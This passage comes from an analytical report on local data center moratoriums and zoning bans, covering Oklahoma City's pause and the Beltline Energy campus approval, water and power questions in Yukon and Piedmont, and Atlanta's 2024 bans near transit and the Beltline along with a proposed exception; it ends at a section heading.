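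Amy McAlester, a nearby resident, asked what the city would earn after the one-time payment. Pillmore answered that its electric franchise fees, which a utility pays to use a city's streets, would rise by $8 million to $12 million a year. The land sale was for a 500 MW data center. If it ran at full load all year, the mayor's estimate would equal about $1.80 to $2.70 per megawatt-hour. Franchise fees usually depend on electricity sales, so a half-empty campus would bring in roughly half as much.

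Another resident, Julia Seay, asked the council to wait because people were hearing contradictory things about data centers. Beltline's secrecy added to the confusion. OK Energy Today's *Tale of 3 cities and data centers* (2026) reported that the company required Yukon to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The backlash led to the vice-mayor's resignation and a petition for the mayor to step down, according to Investigate Midwest (2026), a nonprofit newsroom. In April 2026, Beltline held a community meeting in Yukon to answer questions, but kept reporters out and ended it early.

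Developers often want secrecy while they buy land so that owners don't raise their prices, but that reason is weak here because the city owned the land and its residents would have benefited from a higher price.

### How large the campus would be

Published figures for the project differ by as much as a factor of 15, partly because some cover only the Yukon land.

| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
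|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Yukon land | The buyer's stated plan in 2025, reported by OK Energy Today |
| 0.5 gigawatts (500 MW) | Yukon land | The same 2025 plan |
| $15 billion | Both cities | Two economic studies that Beltline commissioned |
| 15 buildings on 480 acres | Both cities | The same two studies |
| 450 permanent jobs | Both cities | The same two studies |
| 1,000 MW | Both cities | Planned capacity, reported by Investigate Midwest |
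| Up to 2.5 million gallons of treated wastewater a day | Water that Yukon might sell | A planning memo, reported by Investigate Midwest |

The two power figures are consistent if Yukon's land would hold about half of the campus, but the two investment figures would still conflict. A billion dollars for 500 MW is $2 million per megawatt, while $15 billion for 1,000 MW is $15 million per megawatt. If both were right, the Oklahoma City half would cost 14 times as much as the Yukon half. The $1 billion was probably an early figure or covered only a first phase, since data centers commonly cost around $10 million per megawatt to build, excluding the computers.

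The $15 billion figure is more believable for a campus of this size, but it is still a developer's projection. Beltline began by securing land for solar farms and selling the projects to investors, and Investigate Midwest reports that it was using a similar model for data centers. It had developed more than a dozen solar farms, but in July 2026 its website listed no completed data center. A later owner may therefore decide how much to spend and how many of the 15 buildings to put up.

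The studies also projected $543 million in tax revenue over 25 years, or about $22 million a year. Tax abatements, which local governments often offer to attract such projects, could reduce that considerably. The 450 jobs come to 30 per building, similar to the small workforces at other data centers.

At full capacity, the campus would use about as much electricity as Oklahoma City uses on average, according to Investigate Midwest, and more than twice as much as Google's data center in Pryor, the largest in the state. If its 1,000 MW were divided evenly among 15 buildings, each would use about 67 MW. Each building could then have fit under the 75 MW limit the council set in May, if a developer had proposed them one at a time on land with the right zoning.

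### One campus and two zoning cases

Local reports differed on how many projects the April moratorium exempted. Oklahoma City Free Press reported "two upcoming data center projects" on the far western edge, and KGOU also reported two facilities. By November, KTOK's *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026) was describing a single proposal near Yukon.

Beltline's single campus needed two zoning cases. On January 15, 2026, the Oklahoma City Planning Commission voted 7 to 0 to recommend rezoning two tracts for Beltline, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center wins rezoning approval from OKC planning board*. One is 111.5 acres at 3025 North Frisco Road, north of Interstate 40, and the other is 184 acres at 13921 NW 23rd Street, south of the interstate. These 295.5 acres and Yukon's 184.5 acres add up to the 480 acres in Beltline's studies. Two of the landowners, Gamma Resources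 LLC and the Tony R. Kouba Living Trust, were applicants in both cases.

The commission's documents identify the Frisco Road tract as PUD-2105, one of two case numbers Hoodline gave for the exempted requests. The other, PUD-2124, is almost certainly the NW 23rd Street tract. The moratorium exempted two cases, and *City Council approves zoning for massive data center in west OKC* (Fieldcamp, 2026) reports that in October the council approved two zoning measures for Beltline's development, which had been exempt since April. Both exempted cases must therefore be Beltline's.

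Beltline may have filed two cases because the interstate separates the tracts and their owners are not all the same. In practice, the April exception for "certain pending rezoning requests" helped only one company with one campus, although its wording suggested that it covered a class of applicants.

This weakens but does not remove the contrast with the two sites that the council exempted by name in May. Beltline's first case had been on the Planning Commission's agenda since October 2025, six months before the moratorium, so nobody could say the company had rushed to beat the deadline. That gave the council a fair reason to let the case continue. But the council had no legal duty to do so, because a pending application gives an Oklahoma owner no vested right, and the moratorium was meant to give the city time to study hyperscale campuses like this one.

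### The neighbors' objections

Several neighbors opposed the rezoning before the Planning Commission voted. Adam Slattery called continuous mechanical noise, heavy electricity demand and high water use legitimate concerns, and asked what would happen when the data center closed. Slattery said that without a decommissioning plan, neighbors could be left with "a large, obsolete structure in our backyard."

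Sam Minick objected that the area was "hot" for housing and that the city was putting "a real ugly industrial center" there. Population figures give this some support. Canadian County, which includes Yukon, was Oklahoma's fastest-growing county, and a study for Yukon projected about 23% more residents in 25 years. But land beside an interstate is often used for industry, and many home buyers would rather not live there.

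Pencia Truhan, who keeps rescue horses on five acres less than half a mile from the site, told Investigate Midwest that Beltline's representatives had given different answers about water at different meetings. "They don't even know what they're doing or what their plan is," Truhan said. Beltline had still not said publicly how it would cool the buildings, so the answers may have differed because the company had not decided.

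Jerimy Meek, the planning commissioner for the ward, defended the recommendation by saying the city had been heavily involved for months and had sent a delegation to tour a hyperscale data center. He said the tour helped officials understand what they did and did not want. A tour is useful for judging noise and appearance, but much less useful for judging the load on the local grid or a town's water supply in 2035.

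### The conditions

The conditions the city negotiated matter especially if Beltline sells the project, because zoning conditions stay with the land and bind the next owner, unlike assurances made at a community meeting.

GatherGov's *Real Estate Developments in Oklahoma City, OK* (2026), an AI-generated digest of city meetings, lists the same conditions for both tracts as they stood around the beginning of March. Its details need some caution because it gives the Frisco Road site as 160 acres instead of 111.5, and the city and Beltline kept negotiating for nearly eight months afterward.

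The noise limit at that stage was 60 dBA, about the level of ordinary conversation. Hoodline's report that staff wanted lower noise at the property line suggests that the limit applied there. Bommarito puts the noise outside a hyperscale building at 75 to 85 decibels, so it would have to drop by 15 to 25 decibels before it left the site. Much of that drop could come from distance. Sound from a single compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that produces 80 decibels at 50 feet produces about 60 at 500 feet. Larger setbacks would therefore achieve part of what a lower noise limit would. A row of buildings is harder to quiet than one machine, because the sources add up and the sound fades more slowly close to them.

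A limit of 60 dBA constrains a large campus, but it is not especially strict for a sound that continues all night. The "A" stands for a weighting that imitates human hearing and so counts low frequencies for less, including those in a data center's hum. GatherGov reports that groups in Canadian County had raised the health risks of infrasound, which is too low to hear. A-weighted measurements barely register infrasound, so the condition would not settle whether it harms anyone at these levels.

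Beltline could test its backup generators only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., Monday to Friday. This would spare neighbors the noise of evening and weekend tests, but presumably not the noise of generators running overnight during a power outage.

The developer had to obtain a "will-serve" letter from the utility stating that it could supply the project with electricity. GatherGov expected this to be a sticking point, because OG&E might not want to write such a letter before state regulators had approved its rates. The requirement protects the city from approving a campus that the grid cannot supply. The state's new ratepayer law, not this requirement, addresses who pays for new power lines and plants.

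The city was also pressing large projects to cool with treated wastewater instead of drinking water. For Beltline, the obvious supplier was Yukon.

David Box, the attorney representing Beltline, told the council in October that the deferrals had produced "the most restrictive and most regulated PUD" of Box's career in Oklahoma City. Box had an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe because a project with 15 times the usual problems will tend to have the most rules. Most planned unit developments are for things like housing and shops, and few of those need a decibel limit or a letter from the electric company.

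Comparing Beltline with other data centers is more useful, though Oklahoma City had few. In July 2025 Box presented PUD-2077, a proposal for a small data center with no staff on site. It already included setbacks and limits on generator testing, according to Citizen Portal's *Planning commission backs rezoning for small unmanned data center* (2025), an AI-written meeting summary. So some of Beltline's restrictions were not new, and a small building and a 1,000 MW campus had the same kinds of rules. A campus needs rules strict enough for its size, and Box's comparison does not show whether Beltline's are.

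Box also told the council that the document had "solved for all of those concerns" that people have about data centers. That claim is much harder to accept, because none of the conditions in GatherGov's account deals with decommissioning, and a condition on the source of cooling water does not by itself limit how much the campus uses.

### Twelve deferrals and a vote

The Planning Commission deferred the Frisco Road case twice, in October and November 2025, before its unanimous vote in January. The case reached the council's agenda on March 10, 2026, and the council deferred it twelve times. On October 27, the council approved both zoning measures, clearing the way for what Fieldcamp calls the city's first hyperscale data center.

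Fieldcamp reports that the city and Beltline spent those seven months making the proposal meet zoning requirements and trying to address residents' concerns about noise and utilities. The moratorium probably gave the city more bargaining power from April onward. A developer who loses a rezoning vote can normally revise the plan and apply again, but if the council had refused Beltline, the moratorium would have blocked a new application for anything over 75 MW until it ended. Beltline therefore had good reason to accept another delay or condition instead of demanding a vote.

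The council's timing is still hard to defend. Two weeks later it voted to keep the moratorium for another year because, as KTOK reported, city leaders wanted more time to study the effects on electricity, water and nearby neighborhoods. Those were also the main questions about Beltline's campus, the largest proposal the city had.

The city approved the Beltline Energy campus, its biggest case, before it had finished its study. That decision can reasonably be defended because writing rules for one site is easier than writing them for every possible site. Staff had worked on this one for over a year, knew where the houses were, and could fit the conditions to them. This argument works better for noise and setbacks than for power and water, where the effects depend on everything else connected to the same system.

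### What Yukon still had to decide

Oklahoma City's vote gave Beltline zoning for about 62% of the campus land. Yukon's part was still unsettled when Investigate Midwest reported on it in July. Beltline had asked for more time to submit the water agreement it needed to complete the land purchase. It was unclear whether either city's part would go ahead without the other.

In another 4 to 1 vote, Yukon's city council created a class of industrial reclaimed water in the city code, which would let the city sell treated wastewater for cooling, according to OK Energy Today's *Yukon City council approves another step toward data center*. Former mayor Shelli Selby cast the only vote against. City Manager Jeff Deckard said the city should have done this years earlier because several local businesses could have used the water. The council still had to approve the water agreement, and OG&E still had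 to reach a deal to supply the power.

The 2.5 million gallons a day in the planning memo is a maximum. Beltline's actual need would depend on its cooling system, and the company had not announced whether it would use open-loop (evaporative), closed-loop or air cooling.

Beltline's campus could need water on the same scale as Google's Pryor data center, the largest in Oklahoma. Investigate Midwest describes the campus's potential 2.5 million gallons a day as more than Pryor uses, but its own figures support this only for the water that evaporates. Google reported using 1.1 billion gallons a year at Pryor, or about 3 million a day. Roughly a quarter of that goes back to the river, and the remaining 2.3 million gallons evaporates.

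The campus could also need most of the wastewater Yukon has to sell. Engineers commonly plan for about 100 gallons of sewage per person per day, or 2.7 million gallons a day for 27,300 people. On a hot day, when cooling demand peaks, the campus might use nearly all of that, leaving little for the other businesses that Deckard mentioned.

Yukon officials had promised that the project would not rely on drinking water. Yukon gets part of its supply from 15 leased wells, whose leases expire in 2035, and buys the rest from Oklahoma City. If the wastewater fell short and Yukon made up the difference with drinking water, Oklahoma City's water system could have to meet some of the extra demand, whatever that city's zoning conditions required.

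State law would do little to prevent this. A 2026 Oklahoma law allows a data center to get a groundwater permit only if its cooling conserves and recycles water, but a data center that buys water from a city needs no permit. Julie Cunningham, director of the Oklahoma Water Resources Board, told Investigate Midwest that the state had not issued a water permit to any data center. The contract between Yukon and Beltline would therefore be the main place to set a daily limit, require a meter and specify what happens in a drought.

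In 2025, Zimmerman had also questioned whether Yukon's treatment plant could handle the water the campus sent back. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so an open-loop system has to drain some of its water regularly, and that water is saltier than what went in. If the plant kept returning it to the campus, the salt would build up. Yukon would have to decide how much of this water to accept and who would pay to treat it.

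If the water agreement failed, Beltline could still try to build on the Oklahoma City side with closed-loop or air cooling. Either would ease the water problem, but air cooling, at least, would increase electricity demand. The company also had other sites in the area, including one in Piedmont, where the city council had approved the site's rezoning by early December, according to Focal News' *Piedmont Council Approves Data Center Rezonings Over Residents' Objections* (2026).

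## The extension to the end of 2027 and decisions in nearby cities

On November 10, 2026, two weeks after approving the Beltline Energy campus, the Oklahoma City Council voted unanimously to extend its moratorium through December 2027. The city would continue to refuse applications for projects above the existing 75 MW limit while officials studied the strain on utilities, environmental effects and noise, Fieldcamp reported.

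These reasons had hardly changed since April. Planning Director Geoff Butler said in a press statement that the extension would give the council time to "evaluate the full scope of the potential impacts," a phrase that also appears in Freeman's April memorandum.

The moratorium could now last 619 days, or about 20 months. An Oklahoma City owner's claim that the city had taken their property would probably fail, because the Supreme Court ruled for the government over a longer pause at Lake Tahoe, and the owner could still put the land to other uses or apply to build a data center of up to 75 MW. The city's position would be weaker if the owner could show that staff did little during the first seven months.

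The extension also helped Beltline Energy. Its campus already had zoning, and no competitor could apply to build another hyperscale campus in the city before 2028 unless the council ended the moratorium early. If the company sells the project, that scarcity should raise the price.

### The unfinished rules

In April, staff had a rough draft of the data center rules and planned to present it that summer. By November, the work seemed less advanced. In the press statement, which Fieldcamp quoted, Butler said staff would research best practices and seek input from a consultant and local stakeholders as they revised the code to add a use unit for data centers.

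Once data centers have a use unit, the code can specify which districts allow them. The city could also create more than one use unit, so that a bank's server building and a 1,000 MW campus fall under different rules. The accompanying standards are harder to write. Staff had already negotiated noise limits and generator hours for individual projects, but a noise limit that works for a large site beside an interstate may be too weak next to an apartment building.

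The rewrite of the zoning code probably slowed the work. Freeman's memorandum included the new use unit in that rewrite, and a large amendment can easily delay a small one. The Beltline Energy cases also took up staff time from March to October. The May exemptions had satisfied the owners who complained loudest, so fewer people were pressing the city to finish.

The council could have adopted the negotiated conditions as provisional rules and improved them later. That would have ended the moratorium sooner, but weak provisional rules might have allowed a campus that would stay for decades. Waiting was safer for the neighbors of future projects but did not help those of the Beltline Energy campus, which already had its own negotiated district.

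### Tulsa, Edmond, Norman and Piedmont

Other Oklahoma cities also found that the rules took longer than they had planned.

| City | Moratorium adopted | First end date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsa | March 25, 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Extension through 2027 likely |
| Oklahoma City | April 21, 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Extended through December 2027 |
| Edmond | June 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Extended through June 2027 |
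| Norman | June 23, 2026 | June 9, 2027 | Still within its first term |

In Tulsa, about 100 miles northeast, councilors had argued from the start about how long the moratorium should last. Laura Bellis, who proposed it, wanted a year so planners would have time to write recommendations and take them through the official process. Phil Lakin suggested 90 days, with an extension if the work was unfinished, because a long pause might deter businesses that benefit from hyperscale data centers. The councilors settled on nine months, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026).

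In August, planners were still studying where data centers could go and how far they must be from homes (Meza, *Tulsa's pause on data centers expires this year. What's next?*, 2026). By December, the council was considering new regulations for large data centers and expected to finish them by March 31, 2027 (Tomlinson, *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*, 2026). Even the full-year pause that Bellis first wanted would have ended six days before that.

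Tulsa also let large projects continue. Its moratorium exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, in the east of the city, and did not affect Project Clydesdale, which was already under construction in the north. Councilor Jackie Dutton, who opposed data centers altogether, objected that developers were putting them in the city's more underserved areas. The moratorium could do little about this because it spared existing proposals.

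Edmond's original ordinance, *An Ordinance Declaring a Moratorium Until December 31, 2026* (City of Edmond, 2026), covered rezonings and building permits, as Oklahoma City's did, but it also defined the term "data center." The city extended the moratorium in the fall, as Bennett-Steele (2026) reported in *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development*. KTOK gives the new end date as June 2027, which makes the extension half as long as Oklahoma City's. A shorter extension puts more pressure on staff to finish their work, though the council can extend it again.

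*Norman City Council enacts data center moratorium* (France, 2026) reports that the council voted unanimously for the moratorium. The mayor knew of no data center proposal in Norman at the time and wanted the city to act before one arrived, according to the same article. Because no applicant was waiting, Norman could write its rules without deciding whom to exempt.

By contrast, the council in Piedmont, northwest of Oklahoma City, reportedly approved rezoning for two data center projects on December 3. According to Focal News, they are a Beltline Energy campus and Project Open Sky, proposed by the Houston developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure. A second article from the same site, The Oklahoma City Focal's *Piedmont Council Rezones Nearly 1,300 Acres for Data Centers Over Residents' Objections* (2026), gives both votes as 4 to 1 but names five people who voted in favor and one who voted against,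 so either the count or the list is wrong. Neither article names its reporter, and neither the city nor an established news outlet had confirmed the approvals by December 5. The proposals themselves are well documented, since Cloverleaf's executives discussed theirs in interviews.

If the report is right, Piedmont's city council approved both data center projects ten days after voting to delay them, and authorized the city manager to hire lawyers to help with funding and development agreements. The council had voted 3 to 2 for the delay on November 23, citing unanswered questions about electricity, water, sewer capacity and the wording of the zoning, according to The Oklahoma City Focal's *Piedmont City Council Delays Two Data Center Proposals* (2026). Members also questioned Beltline Energy's cooling plans because the company was considering alternatives to a closed loop.

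Those agreements could still cover pipes, roads and sewers, but a council has most of its bargaining power before it grants the zoning. Oklahoma City negotiated with Beltline Energy for more than seven months before its vote, while Piedmont left much of the negotiation until after its vote.

### Whether a pause sends projects to the next town

A developer that one city turns away might apply in a nearby one. In that case, Oklahoma City's moratorium would move hyperscale campuses a few miles without reducing the demand on the region's power grid.

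Some of the timing fits this idea. On May 14, about three weeks after Oklahoma City's vote, Baxtel's *Data Center News* reported that Cloverleaf had asked Piedmont to annex and rezone 633 acres. On April 30, five weeks after Tulsa's moratorium began, officials in nearby Broken Arrow learned that a company was interested in building a data center there.

But Cloverleaf almost certainly chose Piedmont before Oklahoma City voted, because three weeks is very little time to find 633 acres, reach terms with the owners and prepare a rezoning application. Beltline Energy had also already been looking at several towns. It had floated a project in Luther, northeast of Oklahoma City, around May 2025, according to Luther Register News' *Luther Board Agenda includes items calling for a Data Center ordinance* (2026), though it had not filed an application there. Sand Springs, next to Tulsa, rezoned 827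 acres for a Google data center seven weeks before Tulsa's moratorium, according to Tulsa Flyer's *Sand Springs council votes 6-1 to allow giant data center* (2026).

The Broken Arrow case is no clearer. In mid-May the city still did not know the company's name, so it could not have known whether the company had tried Tulsa first. The company's letter of intent to buy 52 acres then expired, according to the City of Broken Arrow's *Data Center moratorium to be considered* (2026). The city manager recommended a moratorium, and on June 15 the council adopted one lasting six months.

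Most of the projects with a known history began before the moratoriums, but this does not rule out a smaller effect on where developers build. A developer with sites in several towns can invest in one that still accepts applications, and a project that a moratorium diverted in the spring might not become public until 2027.

City Manager Freeman said in April that applicants were already talking to Oklahoma City staff. Their names would be the most useful evidence, because if one of them later filed in Piedmont or Edmond, the moratorium might have moved that project. Dates alone can't show this, since they would also fit a statewide rush in which developers applied everywhere and councils paused in response.

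The timing better supports the idea that moratoriums spread from town to town. Edmond, Broken Arrow and Norman all adopted theirs in June, and Norman did so without any known data center proposal. Councils may have feared that projects would move to their cities, whether or not this was happening.

### The power lines that attract developers

Access to electricity probably influences where developers build data centers more than the moratoriums do. A large data center needs hundreds of megawatts in one place, and few parts of the grid can supply that without major new transmission lines, which take years to permit and build.

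Several 345-kilovolt transmission lines meet at the Mathewson Substation near Piedmont. *Data center plans converge on single OKC metro power corridor*, a report from the nonprofit newsroom Oklahoma Watch published by Oklahoma City Free Press, quotes Aaron Bilyeu, Cloverleaf's chief development officer, calling it "one of the strongest points on the electrical grid" in Oklahoma. Bilyeu said the company had taken an option on land next to the substation. Cloverleaf prepares sites before finding users for them, so he had a reason to praise the location. But Jay Shidler, who recruits businesses for the state, also ranked electricity first, ahead of land and workers.

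A new 38-mile, $72 million power line between Mathewson and the Redbud power plant near Luther is due to open in 2027. The Southwest Power Pool, which coordinates the grid across 14 states, planned it to relieve congestion on the western side of the Oklahoma City area, years before data centers became a major factor in its planning. Beltline Energy has proposed data centers in four places. Two of them, Piedmont and Luther, are at the ends of this line, and the others are Yukon and Oklahoma City. The company declined to discuss its plans, so its reasons for choosing these places are unconfirmed, but the pattern matches what Cloverleaf described.

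Sunderesh Heragu, an engineering professor at Oklahoma State University, compared the line to a new highway that attracts traffic. Heragu also said that developers need water, telecommunications and land, and that none of these is enough without the others. Developers therefore have some choice of site, but only within reach of a strong grid connection. A moratorium in Oklahoma City is unlikely to send a hyperscale campus to just any town in the state, but it could more easily send one to Piedmont, which is even closer to the same substation.

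### What zoning cannot settle

Oklahoma City can block a data center campus within its own limits but not in Piedmont, and the same regional grid serves both cities. Zoning also does not determine who pays for the power lines and plants that a data center needs. Utilities normally recover these costs through customers' bills. If a utility spent $300 million on equipment for one campus and divided the cost equally among a million customers, each would pay $300.

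The Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 (House Bill 2992) is meant to prevent this. It took effect on July 1 and covers large electricity users such as data centers, cryptocurrency mines and AI facilities, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026). If legislators kept the 75 MW threshold from the April version of the bill, neither the state law nor Oklahoma City's moratorium would cover a 70 MW data center.

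Under the act, the large customer must pay the costs it causes, including those of its grid connection, and the utility may not shift them to other customers. City of Broken Arrow's *City supports new law protecting ratepayers* (2026) explains that every electricity supplier in the state must write separate rates and terms for large customers. These customers must generally sign up for at least ten years and provide financial security, such as a guarantee, in case they leave early. A power plant can last for decades, so if a data center closed after four years, the utility would still be paying for equipment that other customers might not need.

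The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, enforces the act for the companies it regulates, including OG&E, and may write more detailed rules. The governing bodies of city-owned utilities and cooperatives must make sure themselves that costs are not shifted. This is a weaker check where a city council runs the utility and also wants the project.

The act is also meant to reduce secrecy. A large user or its developer that buys land outside a city or industrial park must notify the commission, the county and all adjacent landowners within 60 days, or pay $1,500 for each day of violation. But the notice comes after the purchase, and land inside city limits is exempt, so the rule would not have helped the neighbors of the Beltline Energy campus in Oklahoma City and Yukon. A developer might also avoid the requirement by having a city annex the land before the purchase.

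Representative Brad Boles, who wrote the bill, said people considered it "probably the most aggressive ratepayer protection bill in the country this year." It seems strong on equipment that a utility builds for one customer, but the cost of shared equipment is harder to assign. Planners justified the Mathewson-Redbud line before the data centers arrived, so regulators may find that the data centers did not cause its cost, even if they eventually use much of its capacity.

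The act also does not limit how much electricity data centers use in total. The Southwest Power Pool expects demand in its region to nearly double over the next decade. If supply does not keep up, power could become more expensive for everyone, even if every data center pays for its own connection.

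## Atlanta's bans of 2024 and 2025 and the first request for an exception

Oklahoma City paused applications while its staff wrote rules, but the Atlanta City Council added permanent prohibitions to its zoning code on September 3, 2024, without a pause. Later that month, a council member who had sponsored the prohibitions proposed an exception.

### The two ordinances

Ordinance 24-O-1222 defined the term "data center" and prohibited data centers within half a mile (2,640 feet) of a high-capacity transit stop. Holmes (2024), the city's zoning director, explained in a November memorandum that the city counts transit as high-capacity if it runs in its own lane for at least part of its route, gets priority at traffic signals, or both. That includes bus rapid transit stops and the rail stations of MARTA, metro Atlanta's public transit system. The prohibited area around each stop is about 500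 acres, although the areas around neighboring stations overlap. It should grow without another vote whenever a new qualifying stop opens.

Ordinance 24-O-1218 prohibited data centers in the Beltline Overlay District, which follows the 22-mile Beltline loop and adds rules to each property's ordinary zoning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the council had already used the district to keep out new storage facilities, gas stations and drive-through restaurants.

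The definition covers any facility that houses and uses equipment for the "storage, management, processing, or transmission" of digital data. It sets no minimum floor area or power demand, and it applies regardless of whose data the facility handles. It therefore includes a bank's server building and a hyperscale campus, which both store and process data, and a carrier hotel, which transmits it. Unlike Oklahoma City, Atlanta did not exempt data centers of up to 75 MW.

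The Beltline rule is broader still. It prohibits data centers "either as a principal or accessory use," according to an August memorandum by Holmes (2024). An accessory use is one that serves a property's main use, such as a garage beside a house. Holmes also wrote that a data center can be a dedicated space within a building. Read literally, the rule would stop a new office building near the trail from having its own server room, though the city probably did not intend that.

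The bans had broad support. All 14 sitting council members sponsored the Beltline ordinance, and 13 sponsored the transit ordinance. Of the city's 25 Neighborhood Planning Units, 22 approved both, one approved them with conditions, and two voted against them.

### The case for keeping the land for other uses

Jason Dozier and Matt Westmoreland, who led the effort, introduced the ordinances in May 2024. Dozier wanted to keep the land for housing, retail, transportation and green space, according to Axios' *Politic-ATL* (2024). Westmoreland argued that stations and the Beltline succeed when many people live or work nearby. "Data centers don't provide any housing and they provide very few jobs," he said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta City Council bans data centers in some areas* (2024). Holmes added that data centers tend to have little connection to the street, which makes walking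 past them less pleasant and less safe.

Dozier also said that every data center takes the place of an apartment building, a commercial building or a grocery store, which is true only where somebody else wants to build on the land. Young Woo, a New York developer, had owned 17 acres near the Beltline's Westside trail since 1996 without managing to redevelop them. Woo said high interest rates had made it hard to finance anything except a data center, Data Center Dynamics reported. He had an obvious interest in saying so. If he was right, the ban would leave his site unchanged for some years, but a council may reasonably prefer that to losing the land to a data center for decades.

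The legislation described data center projects rising from over 235 MW in the first half of 2023 to over 730 MW in the second. The Atlanta newspaper reported a 211% increase "between 2022 and 2023," the largest in the country. This is almost certainly the same figure with different dates, since going from 235 to 730 is also a 211% increase. Bisnow's *$17B Data Center Campus Planned South Of Atlanta*, citing the real estate firm CBRE, reported that developers had 1,300 MW under way by the middle of 2024, 76% more than in the second half of 2023. That was more than five times the amount in the first half of 2023.

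That total covers the whole metropolitan area, and many of the largest projects were in distant suburbs. It shows a regional boom but is weak evidence of how much land near stations was at risk. Dozier gave better, local evidence when he told Bisnow that the Beltline's existing infrastructure and empty warehouses had long attracted data centers, including one in his own district.

City officials were also worried about water. In July 2024, Public Works Commissioner Al Wiggins told the council that data centers proposed in south Fulton County, where Atlanta supplies water to several smaller cities, could use millions of gallons a day. The bans could not apply to those projects because Atlanta's zoning stops at the city limits.

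### The industry's objection and the projects already filed

Mike Lash, who worked on data center deals at CBRE, called the ban shortsighted. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he said there was now "no mechanism" for building data centers near the city's main fiber-optic networks, and that urban data centers tend to be much smaller than hyperscale ones. His criticism of the definition is fair because the ban covers downtown, where Atlanta's carrier hotels are. The council could have exempted carrier hotels or small facilities and still kept out the large ones.

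But the sponsors' main argument applied to small data centers too. A small data center beside a station also has few workers and no residents, and it may have no shop windows. Exempting it would have addressed the industry's complaint, but the council would have lost part of what it wanted.

The bans allowed existing data centers to remain but could prevent them from expanding. Holmes said the bans would not affect projects whose developers had applied for a special administrative permit before the vote. One of these was a 300,000-square-foot data center at Centennial Yards, a $5 billion downtown redevelopment. The data center's developer had applied only the week before, and the building would in effect extend an existing data center run by Digital Realty.

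Woo's company filed its application on August 30, four days before the vote. The newspaper said the application included a 400,000-square-foot data center, but Data Center Dynamics reported that it did not explicitly mention one and that Woo was asking the city to allow one anyway. If Data Center Dynamics is right, Woo's case was much weaker, because an application for shops and offices is little evidence that he was already planning a data center.

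### Antonio Lewis's ordinance

Antonio Lewis, whose district includes Adair Park, had sponsored both bans. In September 2024 he introduced Ordinance 24-O-1481, which would have made data centers near transit a permitted use in one small part of the zoning district for Adair Park and the Historic West End. Seven colleagues joined him as sponsors, according to the City of Atlanta's *Agenda Zoning Review Board* (2024), and all seven had also sponsored the bans. The eight sponsors held a majority of the council's 15 seats, so the exception had a chance of passing, although sponsoring an ordinance doesn't commit a member to vote for it.

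It is less clear who the ordinance was for. Nedra Rhone's column *City Council must uphold commitment to data center ban in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) says that Digital Realty requested an exemption for a $500 million building in Adair Park "shortly after the ban." But neither the ordinance's title nor Holmes's memorandum on it names a company. At the time, WABE's *Atlanta City Council keeps ban on data centers near MARTA stations, Beltline* identified the landowner as West End Production Park, which runs a film studio in a former telecommunications building, and reported that it was unclear whether the owners planned a data center at all. Digital Realty may well have been the intended builder, but Rhone's column is weak evidence for it.

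Lewis gave several reasons. In October he said that some property near the Mall West End was poorly suited to homes or shops, and that he wanted a public discussion, according to Axios' *Ordinance would allow data centers in Adair Park, Historic West End* (2024). In December he told WABE that the owners had bought their land before the ban, believing the zoning would not change, and that he only wanted to give them back what they had lost.

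The last reason is the most sympathetic, but it would apply to any owner who bought land near a station before September 2024. The city had already protected owners who had filed plans, and West End Production Park apparently hadn't filed any. Lewis also said the change would affect only three parcels, but the ordinance covered a whole subarea, which Holmes said included a restaurant, a loft apartment building and the studio.

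Dozier, who represented the neighboring district, warned that if the council started "carving things out piecemeal," it would get the spread of data centers it had meant to prevent. Pouya Dianat, president of the neighborhood association Adair Park Today, said residents would consider a thoughtful proposal, but "blanket permission" would produce the cheapest possible building. His complaint was reasonable because the ordinance attached no conditions to the new right. Shayna Barley, vice president of the community organization in nearby Westview, objected to the location, saying in Bunch (2024), *Atlanta council member drops plan for data center after public pushback*, that a building that makes no use of transit did not make sense beside a station.

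Planning staff recommended denial. Holmes wrote that the district required businesses or other active uses at sidewalk level, entrances facing the street, and windows and doors along 65% of a building's frontage, none of which suits a data center. But judging by its title, the ordinance changed only the list of permitted uses, so those design rules would have stayed in force. A developer might have met them by putting shops along the street and the computers behind. It would have been harder to design a building that met Holmes's other objection, that the area was for people to live and work in and a data center would bring few residents or workers.

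Rough Draft Atlanta (2024) reported that NPU-V, which includes Adair Park, and neighboring NPU-T voted against the ordinance. The Zoning Review Board also recommended denial, but the council's Zoning Committee approved the ordinance and sent it to the full council for a vote on December 2.

### The mayor's letter

On the day of the vote, Mayor Andre Dickens asked the council to reject the exception (*Data Centers and Ordinance 24-O-1481*, 2024). He wrote of the September bans that "the council was right then" and should keep to that judgment.

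Dickens's most pointed argument was about race and past neglect. He wrote that data centers were "being pushed into underserved, traditionally African-American areas" that had long gone without fair development and amenities, and he called this unacceptable. In his view, data centers made it harder to build affordable housing, grocery stores, green space and shops, so a neighborhood that already lacked those things would lose some of the best land for them.

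The letter has no figures on where in the city data centers were going, so it doesn't establish a general pattern. The argument is stronger when applied to the ordinance, because Lewis's exception would have opened land near one station in such an area and left the ban in force around every other station.

Lewis drew the opposite conclusion from the same neglect. He told WABE that his job was to get "shovels in the ground." If few private investors want to build on the south side, turning one away is a real loss. Which of them was right depends largely on whether anything better was coming.

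Dickens wrote that a data center would "hamper if not stall" two projects the city supported. The city had recently helped arrange the purchase of the Mall West End for redevelopment, and it was working on Murphy's Crossing, a large project planned around transit. He may have been right, but he did not explain how a single building would stall both projects despite the city's support.

The mayor also gave four numbered reasons. He said that people-centered development should come first near transit and that data centers create "dead zones" with few jobs. He feared that growing demand for electricity would push the utility to build more fossil fuel plants and raise its rates, and he noted that some data centers use millions of gallons of water a day.

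The reasons about land are specific to Adair Park, but those about power and water mostly apply to data centers anywhere in the region, because one built ten miles away can still draw on the same grid and perhaps the same reservoirs. The water figure describes the largest users, and most data centers in the Virginia audit commission's study used far less.

### How the proposal ended

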